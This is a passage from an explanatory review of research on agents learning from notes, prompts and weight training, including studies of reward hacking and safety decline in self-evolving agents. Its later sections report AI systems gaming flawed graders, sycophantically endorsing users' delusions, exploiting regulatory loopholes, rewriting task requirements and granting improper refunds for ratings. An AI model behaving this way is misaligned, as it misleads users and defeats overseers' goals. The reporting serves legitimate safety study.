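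Even a good library might not have saved GLM much. When the researchers gave it 131 functions from the collection that underlies the stream's puzzles, there were no measurable savings on unfamiliar rules, and GLM used the functions in fewer than a tenth of the puzzles. GLM already solved over 90% of the unfamiliar puzzles without notes, and most of its spending went on demonstrations, which it needed to identify each rule. It therefore had less room to improve on this test than Qwen did.

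The advantage for trained weights also depended on a good teacher. GLM was stronger than Qwen and had extra guidance, and its full reasoning was available for training. A developer working with the strongest available model would have no such teacher. Reinforcement learning from Qwen's own successes stalled after a few early wins. The researchers also tried self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers it gives with extra help. Qwen often mistook the teacher's suggested move for one it had already made, and it played worse than before training.

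The main result comes from one training run, and its interval of 0.23 to 0.35 doesn't account for variation between runs. But separate runs with two and four times as many puzzles saved 0.40 and 0.39, so the improvement is unlikely to be a fluke. These experiments are good evidence that a small model can learn a general skill from a few hundred puzzles through weight updates, but they don't show that an agent could train itself this way.

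### Notes that never reach the model

GLM's unguided notes saved much less on familiar rules than its guided ones, partly because the prime-agent harness rarely showed it the right note. In one run that Lenton and colleagues examined, GLM had written 106 notes covering all 25 rules. The harness listed at most six at the start of each puzzle, cut each one off after a few lines, and chose them before GLM had seen the puzzle.

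A familiar rule came back 154 times after GLM had written a note about it. The list included that note only 40 times.

| Was the relevant note listed? | Returns | Solved | Average budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 40 | 10.6% |
| No | 114 | 108 | 23.7% |

GLM used 24.7% of the budget on returning rules when its memory was wiped, so an unlisted note helped very little. GLM could have searched its notes, but it searched or read them on only 43 of the 154 returns. The 40 cases weren't a random sample and may have been easier than the rest, but the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the loss came from failing to retrieve notes.

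Three harnesses running the commercial model GPT-6 Luna failed in different ways. Prime-agent kept a note for later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which it never did. Hermes-agent loaded its stored advice on every return, but the advice was too general to reduce spending. Openclaw moved a memory into its permanent file only after repeated successful searches, and no memory qualified. When the researchers told GPT-6 Luna exactly what to record and where to look for it, all three harnesses saved between 0.62 and 0.72 on familiar rules at the model's high reasoning setting.

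An agent that does badly with notes may therefore have written poor notes or failed to read good ones. These problems need different fixes, and developers can tell them apart by putting the relevant note in the context by hand. But better retrieval wouldn't have closed the gap on unfamiliar rules, since Qwen gained nothing there even when it could see every file.

### When context generalizes better

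Other research has found better generalization from text in the context. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues gave models new information either as text to read or as training data, and the models often generalized more flexibly when they read it in context.

A known weakness of fine-tuning shows how this can happen. A model trained on the sentence "Dana approves travel claims" may learn to complete "Dana approves" but fail when asked who approves travel claims. If the sentence is in its context instead, the model can easily answer.

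The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of learning. A model can reason from a fact in its context, so one written fact may answer many questions. But a program for one ARC rule is little help with the next rule. The skill of working out a rule from examples does carry over, and DAgger's training data demonstrated that skill thousands of times. For the expense agent, a note works well for the company's rule on tips, but a weakness at reading blurry receipts is more likely to need training.

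### How much can each one store?

Context and weights also have different limits on how much they can hold. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure both in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, that answer costs −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If reading some notes raises the probability to 1/2, the cost falls to 1 bit, so the notes have saved 2 bits. For notes and training alike, the average saving is:

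saving = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

Stored information is what the notes or weights hold about the question. Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations. For example, text showing that all answers are dates can help even if it contains nothing about the particular question. Decoding loss is the benefit the model misses by making poor use of what it has.

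A context can store only what fits in its window, while fine-tuning is limited to the number of trainable weights multiplied by the bits in each. The capacity of those weights doesn't grow with the data, and if developers train all of a model's weights, the new information shares that capacity with everything the model learned before.

Chlon and Huang tested these limits on a tiny model with 104,194 weights that predicts numbers from examples. When all the examples fit in its context window, reading them beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per test, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse. Once there were too many examples to fit, reading more of them stopped helping, while the results of fine-tuning continued to improve. Fine-tuning began to do better than reading at 128 examples when the window held 8, and at 256 when it held 16.

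A model may not use text well even when it fits in the context window. In one experiment, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted new passages of Shakespeare better after fine-tuning on four passages than with all four in its context, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token.

These tests used new examples of the same task, so they don't measure transfer to other kinds of task. But they suggest one reason training helped Qwen more than notes did. The replies GLM wrote to train Qwen came to 21.3 million tokens, about 162 times what Qwen could read at once. An agent with notes would have to compress that experience and might leave out the part that generalizes.

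### Copying past attempts

If the notes are raw trajectories with scores attached, the agent may appear to be doing reinforcement learning in its context, repeating what scored well and avoiding what didn't. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing the scores but not the trajectories.

The researchers had agents retry programming problems and simulated science experiments while seeing earlier attempts. Qwen3.5-9B did better this way than when it started fresh each time. But it improved almost as much when the researchers removed the scores or flipped them so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best.

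They then ran six models on 60 programming problems each, for a total of 360 combinations.

| Result of showing past attempts | Combinations |
|---|---|
| No improvement over fresh attempts | 213 |
| Improved, but did at least as well with random or flipped scores | 133 |
| Improved, and did best with the true scores | 14 |

This slightly overstates the case, because ties between true and false scores counted against the true ones. Still, if the scores had caused the improvement, far more than 14 combinations should have done better with true scores than with false ones.

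Copying explains more of the models' behavior. When Qwen was given ten earlier programs without scores, 34.3% of its new programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3% when it was given none. It also copied bad programs. The chance that it reproduced the lowest-scoring program rose from 0.7% to 3.1% when that program was included, and labeling the program with its true low score reduced this only to 2.5%. Telling the model to try something different barely changed how often it copied overall, but moving the best program to the end of the list raised the chance of copying that program from 3.0% to 13.2%.

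Copying is least useful on a new task. The average score was 0.122 when the ten examples came from a different programming problem and 0.250 when they came from the same one. This may help explain why stored trajectories worked so well on AlfWorld's household chores, where many tasks need nearly the same actions.

The results also suggest that agents should keep failed attempts as written explanations instead of raw records. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the programs with Reflexion-style summaries, the copying rate fell to about 12%. They measured only copying in that comparison, so the new programs may not have been better. They tested small and mid-sized models, and scores may influence the largest models more.

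### What it costs to keep reading notes

An agent's notes add input tokens every time the model reads them. A 10,000-token file read in 1,000 calls adds 10 million input tokens. An agent calls the model at every step, so if an expense claim takes 20 steps, 1,000 calls cover only 50 claims.

At the prices Lenton and colleagues list, 10 million input tokens cost $0.20 for Qwen3.5-9B and $1.50 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Providers charge less for text they have processed recently, which could cut GLM's cost to $0.30. At $5 per million tokens, the same input would cost $50.

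Training costs more at the start but adds no notes to the input. It pays for itself after roughly this many calls:

calls = training cost / (tokens in the notes × price per token)

Training Qwen cost about $1,253, including computing time and GLM's replies. At Qwen's price, including a 10,000-token file in every call would cost as much after about 6.3 million calls. GLM's files, which did as well as training did on familiar rules, total 89,000 tokens and would reach that cost after about 700,000 calls.

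For a cheap model, saving input tokens is a weak reason to train unless the agent handles a great many tasks. It is a stronger reason with an expensive model or a larger file, although training an expensive model also costs more. The calculation leaves out the cost of writing the notes and of running a custom model. A better procedure might also make training cheaper, since 152 of the 177 training rounds in the main run left the model unchanged.

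Besides costing more to process, long notes take up room that the agent may need for its current task, and they slow down its answers.

### Combining text and weights

Developers don't have to choose between the two. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, describe a method called E-SPL that improves the prompt and the weights together. Each round works as follows:

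1. The program picks several prompts from a pool, and the model attempts the same problems with each one.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the weights by comparing each attempt with the average for its own prompt.
3. The program ranks the prompts by their average scores and updates a running rating for each, much as a chess league rates its players.
4. A model reads the attempts made with the best prompt, writes down lessons and edits the prompt. Sometimes it also combines the strengths of several prompts. The new versions join the pool.

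The comparison in step 2 separates the effect of the prompt from the model's own skill. If prompt A leads to success in three of four attempts and prompt B in one of four, a success with A scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and a success with B scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The weights therefore get less credit for a success with the more helpful prompt, and the ranking reflects that prompt's advantage.

The weights also change every round, so scores from different rounds aren't comparable. The ratings avoid this by using how prompts rank within a round, where they all use the same weights and problems.

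| Test | Model | Reinforcement learning alone | E-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 math competition | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| HMMT November 2025 math competition | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| BeyondAIME, after training on easier problems | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.8% | 45.1% |
| Questions that need web-style searches | gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 48.6% |

E-SPL also beat prompt evolution alone, which leaves the weights unchanged, in every setting. The BeyondAIME result is the most relevant to new tasks because its problems are at least as hard as the training problems. Some of the other differences are small in absolute terms. For example, the 4.4-point gain on the search test is about three of its 64 questions.

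Zhang and colleagues argue that the prompt accumulates knowledge the model can state, while training the weights improves the model's skill in applying that knowledge. One learned prompt, for example, includes advice to change the order of summation for a certain type of sum. A person can read and correct that advice, but carrying out the algebra still depends on the weights.

Distillation moves lessons from text into weights, as Agent-Reflex does with its recovery rules. Lenton and colleagues describe a newer method, Self-Direction (2026), that distills an agent's own reflections into a small set of added weights. They note that its tests repeated each set of tasks at most three times, so it is unclear how well the lessons last over a longer stream of tasks.

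A lesson distilled into a model's weights takes up no context and can't be missed by a search, but it still needs space in the weights. Chlon and Huang prove that weights can closely reproduce the answers a model gives with notes in its context only if they store nearly as much information about the notes as those answers reveal. Developers should test a lesson as text before training it into the weights, while an operator can still easily delete it.

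Developers could also train a model to write better notes. The reward for a note would be how much it improves the agent's results on later tasks:

reward = later score with the note − later score without it

If the expense agent's later tasks all used the same finance form, training would favor notes about that form. Some of the later tasks would have to use other forms to encourage general lessons. GLM's failure to build reusable functions suggests that telling a model to generalize may not be enough.

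Singhal and colleagues trained their prompt writer in a similar way, which took a lot of computation and gave it little advantage on a new kind of problem.

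## Does optimizing a prompt reveal reward hacking or hide it?

Whether an agent learns through text or weights, it learns whatever raises its score, and the score may be a poor measure of its work. Suppose the company grades its expense agent by the share of claims that the finance system accepts. The system accepts any date in the right format, so training could make the agent more likely to guess when a receipt is hard to read. A prompt optimizer could get the same result by adding "If the date is unclear, enter a recent weekday." Both would be reward hacking, because they raise the score while defeating the purpose of the task. But a manager could find that sentence in the prompt and delete it, which isn't possible with trained weights.

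Experiments suggest that optimized prompts often describe an exploit openly. However, a reader may overlook the description, and deleting it doesn't always stop the reward hacking.

### How text can exploit a flawed score

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces reward hacking to graders that compress a complicated goal into a simpler signal. The signal overrates some outputs, and optimization makes those outputs more common. This can happen without any change to the weights. If a grader favors long answers, training can make the model wordier, and a prompt optimizer can do the same by adding an instruction to elaborate.

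Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, described an early version of this problem in agents that weren't being trained. They use "in-context reward hacking" to mean that a model uses feedback from its earlier outputs to pursue a goal and causes harmful side effects. For example, an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter may reread its earlier tweets and make them more controversial, which attracts more attention but also makes them more toxic. In their simulations, the side effects grew along with the score, and neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could also start gaming tasks by reflecting repeatedly on their attempts, without training on tasks of that kind.

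An exploit in an optimized prompt can recur in every later task, whereas one that appears in a single conversation may end with it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system that reported defects and a second model that judged the explanations for them. After one prompt edit copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real didn't change.

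In another incident that Wahi describes, corrupted labels led an optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. Wrong answers did little harm in Melcer and colleagues' tests of textual gradients, but those tasks didn't depend on a company's own rules.

### How plainly did the prompts state the exploit?

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, built three environments with deliberately flawed rewards.

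| Environment | Task | What the reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint pointing to a wrong answer | Following the hint whenever there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with false or speculative beliefs, after reading notes on how they have treated AI advice | Agreeing with users who trust AI advice, but not with skeptical ones |
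| Word Chain | Link words through familiar phrases, such as "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", then criticize the result | Claiming that the chain has no flaws, because the grader reads the criticism |

Researchers trained some models with reinforcement learning and gave others prompts from GEPA, then compared models that hacked at similar rates. They checked whether the GEPA prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

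In all three environments, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy instructed the model to treat the user's suspicion as a delusion or a reaction to stress if the notes showed that the user consulted professionals or checked facts. If the user followed AI advice without question, the model was to call the suspicion "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech". The trained models only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's claims, and very rarely mentioned that the user's trust affected their answer.

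This comparison favors prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments in which a model can hack without writing out a plan. Cheating on a programming task usually takes planning, so it is easier to spot in a model's reasoning. But in any environment, a prompt has the advantage that a person can read it before deployment, whereas nobody can check a model's reasoning on a task until the model attempts it.

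*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a case where GEPA's prompts revealed an unplanned strategy. The agents had a channel for requesting information. GEPA's prompts for two Qwen models included rules for predicting from visible features of the task, so the agents could succeed without using the channel. This may be good problem-solving rather than reward hacking, but a designer who wanted the agents to use the channel could see from the prompts how they avoided it.

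### What happened when the researchers deleted the exploit?

Biddulph and Carroll next had a model delete descriptions of the exploit from each prompt and keep everything else, a step they call sanitization. The flawed reward and the rate of hacking generally fell, while the true reward, which measures what the researchers wanted, generally rose. The prompts also contained legitimate advice on finding the best answer or organizing a response, so the sanitized versions kept some of what GEPA had learned.

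The researchers knew what to look for because they had designed the flaws, but an operator would have to recognize an instruction as an exploit without that knowledge. Someone checking the expense agent's prompt might mistake "enter a recent weekday" for a sensible default if they didn't know the date had to match the receipt.

An exploit is also easy to miss in a long prompt, so Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically removes passages that don't help raise the reward. It cut detailed instructions about bold text, tone and greetings from the sycophancy prompt, leaving mainly the test for whether a user was trusting and the response for each type of user. Shortening tends to keep the exploit because it earns much of the reward, and a reader can find it more easily in the shorter prompt. Biddulph and Carroll tested shortening and deletion separately, so their results don't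 show how well the two work in sequence.

In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll trained a teacher model with reinforcement learning on the same task and gave its attempts to GEPA. GEPA then found better prompts, even without the teacher's reasoning. The method could therefore help people understand a trained model whose reasoning is missing or unintelligible. But if the final prompt still earns less than the teacher, it must leave out something the teacher does, which could be another exploit. Running GEPA several times and comparing the prompts would show which strategies it finds reliably, though it could miss the same one every time.

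Deleting an exploit from the prompt also offers little protection if a developer later trains the weights on the same flawed reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models playing a persuasion game received definitions of acceptable and misaligned strategies. Before training, this guidance reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. During reinforcement learning, the models quickly returned to those strategies, even though their reasoning identified which ones the guidance prohibited. Systems such as E-SPL, which improve the prompt and the weights together, face this risk.

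### Is text harder to exploit than weights?

Prompts might be safer than training if they change a model's behavior less. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found some evidence for this. Liu, Mou and colleagues simulated 72 systems of rules in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. A model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan to earn as many points as possible. Its instructions don't mention loopholes, but exploiting one may be the best way to score. Whenever a plan succeeds by using a loophole, the program adds a rule against it.

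Liu and colleagues built 32 of the environments from real regulations by removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 had invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those rules into fictional worlds. The table shows the average share of known loopholes that each method found with 60 plans per environment.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
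|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Write 60 plans without feedback | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Revise plans while reading the new rules | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Combine and alter the best plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations. At least one method with frozen weights did as well or better on planted loopholes. In fictional worlds, one such method did so without any feedback.

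The result on real regulations may mean that the other methods searched less effectively, rather than that text leads to safer learning. None of them optimized a reusable prompt or wrote a diagnosis of each failure, as GEPA does. The method that combined plans was based on a prompt optimizer called EvoPrompt, but here it revised the plans themselves. Sixty attempts is also a small budget compared with the thousands of rollouts that GEPA used on most tasks in the comparison with GRPO. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a loophole, the chance of finding it at least once in n independent attempts is:

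1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 45% for 60 attempts and 99.8% for 600. A developer who saw no hacking in a short run might see it after giving the optimizer a larger budget.

Liu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting in a simulation of social media. Wahi points out that this figure comes from a single example and doesn't show how much more reinforcement learning hacks in general. A fairer test of safety would compare methods that had improved the model's real performance by the same amount. Otherwise, a method could look safer only because it finds fewer strategies of any kind, including loopholes.

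One finding does suggest a risk specific to training. After training on the real regulations, the best version of the model found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the environments containing them. Choosing the best version probably exaggerates the gap, but training seems to have taught the model a general skill at finding loopholes. This fits Lenton and colleagues' finding that a skill trained into the weights can carry over to new problems.

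Wahi's paper reports no new experiments on language models, but it uses a small calculation to show why limited changes aren't always safe. An imaginary model has five possible answers of known quality, and the average quality starts at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. One flawed grader overrates two rare, poor answers, and another overrates the most common answer, which is worthless. Simple formulas represent three ways of pursuing a higher score.

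| Method represented | Quality when the grader overrates rare answers | Quality when it overrates the common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training weights | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls |
| Choosing the best-scoring of many answers | Rises to 0.68, then falls toward 0.10 | Falls |
| Changing the prompt | Ends at 0.60 | Falls to 0.04 |

In Wahi's formula, a prompt can shift the model's choices only in a fixed pattern and by a limited amount. These limits keep the model from settling on the rare bad answers but not on the common one, because even a small shift can make that answer dominate. Real prompts may not behave like this formula, so the example shows only that a limited method can still do badly.

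### Prompts that game their criteria

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) studied a less dramatic form of hacking, in which the prompt changes the task so that the output is more likely to pass. They used 148 writing requests with exact requirements, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 tries.

The optimizer PrefPO has a model compare the outputs of two prompts against written criteria, pick the better output and explain its choice. PrefPO then uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, adds an instruction to change the prompt as little as possible. The researchers compared both with TextGrad and had a separate model judge whether the resulting prompts gamed the criteria.

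| Optimizer | Length compared with the original prompt | Prompts flagged for gaming | Requests that passed all 20 final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 2.2 times | 31% | 75.7% |

In one case, TextGrad changed a requirement from at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. This gives the model a safety margin, but it isn't what the user asked for. Other prompts banned words that the original request allowed.

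The true rates of gaming are uncertain because no person checked the judge's decisions, and the judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, before any optimization. The large gap between TextGrad and PrefPO is more informative than either rate. These figures don't apply to GEPA, which the researchers left out of this test because it writes one prompt for a whole set of tasks.

One task was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a particular question as the last line. TextGrad's prompt was 4,002 characters long and banned quotation marks, apostrophes and accented letters anywhere in the poem. PrefPO's was 350 characters and PrefPO-Minimal's was 302. All three prompts passed every time, so TextGrad's extra rules restricted the poem without improving the score.

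Shorter prompts are easier to review, but they can still change the task. PrefPO-Minimal's prompts were less than half as long as PrefPO's, but the judge flagged them only slightly less often. An instruction to write exactly 65 sentences looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer needs the original request to see what changed.

### Does reading the prompt tell you what the model will do?

When an agent's weights are frozen, everything it has learned must be in its text, meaning its prompts, lessons and memory. But to catch a reward hack, someone has to read that text and predict how the model will respond to it.

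Biddulph and Carroll respond to the worry about long prompts by noting that each optimization run produces only one prompt, so a person can inspect it carefully. This is reasonable for an agent with one standing prompt, but less practical for PrefPO's 148 separate prompts or for an agent that revises its instructions after every task.

A model could do the reading instead, as in the deletion experiments, but it may not be reliable. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative, even though it had written the plans in ordinary language. It did better when a plan used explicit legal or ethical terms, and it often missed plans that relied on unclear procedures. A stronger or independent reviewer might catch more.

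Harmless-looking wording can also trigger hacking. In a few of Biddulph and Carroll's tests, a model deleted the main description of the exploit but left phrases that encouraged it. Some Hinted MMLU questions gave the hint as a fake program that appeared to grade the answer. A prompt that said "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the program's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of hacked answers could have a similar effect without any instruction to hack.

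Biddulph and Carroll respond that hacking still fell in these cases and that a person could probably spot the odd phrases. This seems likely for the pseudoscientific jargon. The sentence about a grading script is harder to catch because it sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know that some questions contain one. Wahi also notes that a one-line edit can change a model's behavior a lot while a long addition may change it little, so reviewers need to test what the model does as well as read its prompt.

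In principle, a prompt could be unreadable. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) shows that researchers can often replace an ordinary prompt with one that people can't understand but that makes the model behave similarly. Some optimizers produce such prompts by using numerical gradients to choose each piece of text. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless the model that writes the prompts is specifically trained to be obscure.

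That reply may not hold for future optimizers. Biddulph and Carroll themselves suggest training the model that writes the prompts with reinforcement learning, as RLPE does. If the reward depends only on the score, nothing in the training favors clear wording, so the prompts could become harder to understand without anyone intending it. RLPE's instructions to avoid guessing and trace every step show that this isn't inevitable.

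Reviewing prompts during the search could make the problem worse. If a developer rejected every prompt that openly described an exploit and let the optimizer continue, prompts that caused the same behavior indirectly would survive, so the search would favor vague wording. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models for 100 rounds while adding rules against each loophole. Later plans often kept the same exploit in wording that seemed to comply with the new rules. That experiment changed the weights, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt optimization. Biddulph and Carroll avoided this pressure by deleting exploits only after GEPA had finished.

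An optimized prompt can also fail to mention hacking that the model does anyway. In an early version of Word Chain, the task instructions told the model to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so GEPA's prompt didn't need to tell it to hide flaws. The researchers fixed this by asking the model for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. To find out whether a reward encourages hacking, a developer may need to start with a model that doesn't already hack.

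When a prompt reveals an exploit, the developer can fix the reward as well as the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll suggest removing accidental hints from the questions in Hinted MMLU and hiding the model's self-criticism from the grader in Word Chain. These fixes would also protect models that developers later train with reinforcement learning, whose weights are much harder to inspect than a prompt.

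## Can harmless experience make an agent less safe?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that agents carried out more harmful requests after storing lessons from ordinary, harmless tasks. This is surprising because the agents' weights were frozen, so they should still have refused whatever their developers trained them to refuse. The reward-hacking experiments differed in that their score was flawed from the start.

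### A coding agent that refused less

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws strategies from its past attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and learned from 50 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which raised its success rate from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code in the RedCode-Gen test.

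Without the strategies in its context, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and one attack succeeded (0.6%). With them, it refused 54.4%, and 33 attacks succeeded (20.6%). Shao and colleagues describe this as a 45% reduction in refusals. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The grading guide scores irrelevant, incomplete and poor-quality code separately, so many of the requests the agent stopped refusing didn't produce working malware.

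The change in prompt may have caused part of this. The original prompt only described the agent as a helpful coding assistant. The later prompt also instructed it to learn from previous successful tasks and use their strategies to complete the current one. That instruction might make an agent more compliant regardless of the strategies' content.

Training can cause the same problem. Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained on coding or planning tasks they generated themselves, and all became less safe. In one case, further safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

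### Refunds for a good rating

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent read six past interactions, three successful and three failed, along with how often each type of action had succeeded, and then received a new request. In one case, a customer asked about the company's exchange policy. Refunds had earned high ratings and explanations had earned low ones, so the agent issued a refund. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a user with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing.

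None of the seven models did anything unsafe in these cases without the records. In one of three runs with the records, a model acting as judge found unsafe responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 of the 40 cases, from Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and from GPT-5 in 14. Claude Sonnet 4 responded unsafely in all ten service cases but in none of the finance cases, where it refused to advise someone on stealing from a grandmother's retirement account. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger or crime triggers a model's safety training more strongly.

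The researchers wrote the biased records in these cases, so the cases show that such records can sway an agent, but not how often they arise. The service prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so the agent was pursuing a flawed score it had been given.

In one simulation, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own record while serving simulated customers for 100 rounds. The researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request, and had then begun to favor refunds. A single high rating for a bad decision can apparently be enough to cause such a change, though this was one simulation with few test requests.

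### Seven models and only harmless memories

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a broader test using memories drawn only from harmless tasks. They first used Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures from past trajectories. Web agents learned from the 812 WebArena tasks, and household agents learned from 269 chores in a simulator. They then froze the memories and gave the agents separate safety tests. The table shows how often the agents behaved unsafely, averaged over seven models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3).

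| Safety test | No memory | With harmless memories | Rise for individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART: 100 harmful tasks in a web browser | 47.1% | 59.0% | 6 to 14 points |
| Agent-SafetyBench: 657 risky web situations | 48.8% | 52.2% | 1.8 to 6.7 points |
| SafeAgentBench: 269 hazardous household instructions | 22.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 to 11.9 points |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, so the overall effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues report relative increases, which look larger than the changes in percentage points. They list GPT-4o's rise on BrowserART from 37% to 50%, for example, as 35.1%.

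Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which adds lessons after every task. The unsafe rate rose early and stayed high. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless web tasks, and its unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. They describe this as a continuing decline in safety. But the rise was only three points in a single model, so the run is better evidence that the agent doesn't recover by itself than that it keeps getting worse.

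The tests also count some fairly mild acts as unsafe. The household instructions include throwing an egg and pouring water on an alarm clock, as well as putting a lit candle in a cabinet.

### What in the memories causes the harm?

Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent learns to comply from records of its successes. Harmless tasks give it no reason to refuse, so its lessons are all about how to finish them. One household agent that agreed to break a window had just read advice about following a sequence of steps and locating objects efficiently. The expense agent could develop a similar habit if every stored lesson ends with a successful claim, because none would describe a claim it should have declined to file.

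The researchers tested this explanation in several ways. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more harmless lessons at a time. The researchers also added 50 harmful tasks to the stream. Storing only successful completions of these tasks raised the unsafe rate further, while storing refusals held it down. This comparison is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because the memory system stayed the same and only the recorded behavior changed.

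Researchers also examined the cases in which adding memories made a safe response unsafe. On BrowserART, they attributed most of these changes to lessons about carrying out actions. On the household test, however, they attributed 18% to 39% of the changes, depending on the model, to lessons that helped the agent put its plan in the right format. Those agents may have seemed safer without memory only because they had failed to produce a usable plan, so some of the measured decline in safety may reflect greater competence.

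Another possible cause is that a longer context weakens the effect of the safety instructions that come before it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of about the same length, which mostly restated how to plan a task. The table shows the average unsafe rates for five models.

| What the agent read | BrowserART | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 41.2% | 23.3% |
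| Prompt with retrieved lessons | 53.4% | 29.9% |
| Prompt with filler of similar length | 42.6% | 22.7% |

Length alone didn't cause the decline here. But the agents retrieved only three short lessons at a time, so length might still matter for an agent that reads tens of thousands of tokens of notes. The lessons also came with an introduction that presented them as experience that might help with the task. The filler had no such introduction, so the introduction could have contributed to the decline.

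None of these experiments directly tests whether agents become less safe because a model drops a lesson's conditions when rewriting it. The closest evidence comes from lessons that were harmless in general but unsafe in a sensitive setting, such as advice to activate key objects when applied to a candle. People judged these lessons to be the main cause of 30% to 61% of the changes from safe to unsafe behavior. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving agents the same lesson with and without its original conditions.

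### Misleading memories and biased feedback

An agent's experience is rarely all harmless. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with memories that mixed correct information with misleading entries, such as a story about coffee curing a headache, with no medical caution included. The benchmark has 108 cases in which an agent answers questions about subjects such as health and finance, and 83 in which it uses tools such as email. Each case has three rounds, and the agent's responses go into its memory. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious responses.

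Xie and colleagues compared two defenses. One added safety instructions to the prompt. The other also gave the agent a tool for correcting its memories and, for the questions only, web search. The table shows the unsafe rate in the final round, averaged across nine models.

| Test | No defense | Safety instructions | Correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 75.2% | 54.5% | 35.4% |
| Questions, with biased feedback | 85.5% | 69.6% | 49.9% |
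| Tool use | 84.3% | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Tool use, with biased feedback | 90.1% | 87.0% | 81.9% |

On both tests, agents were less safe with biased feedback than without it, whichever defense they had. The correction tool helped much more with questions than with tool use, perhaps because agents could check facts on the web. Most models also got worse at spotting misleading memories over successive rounds.

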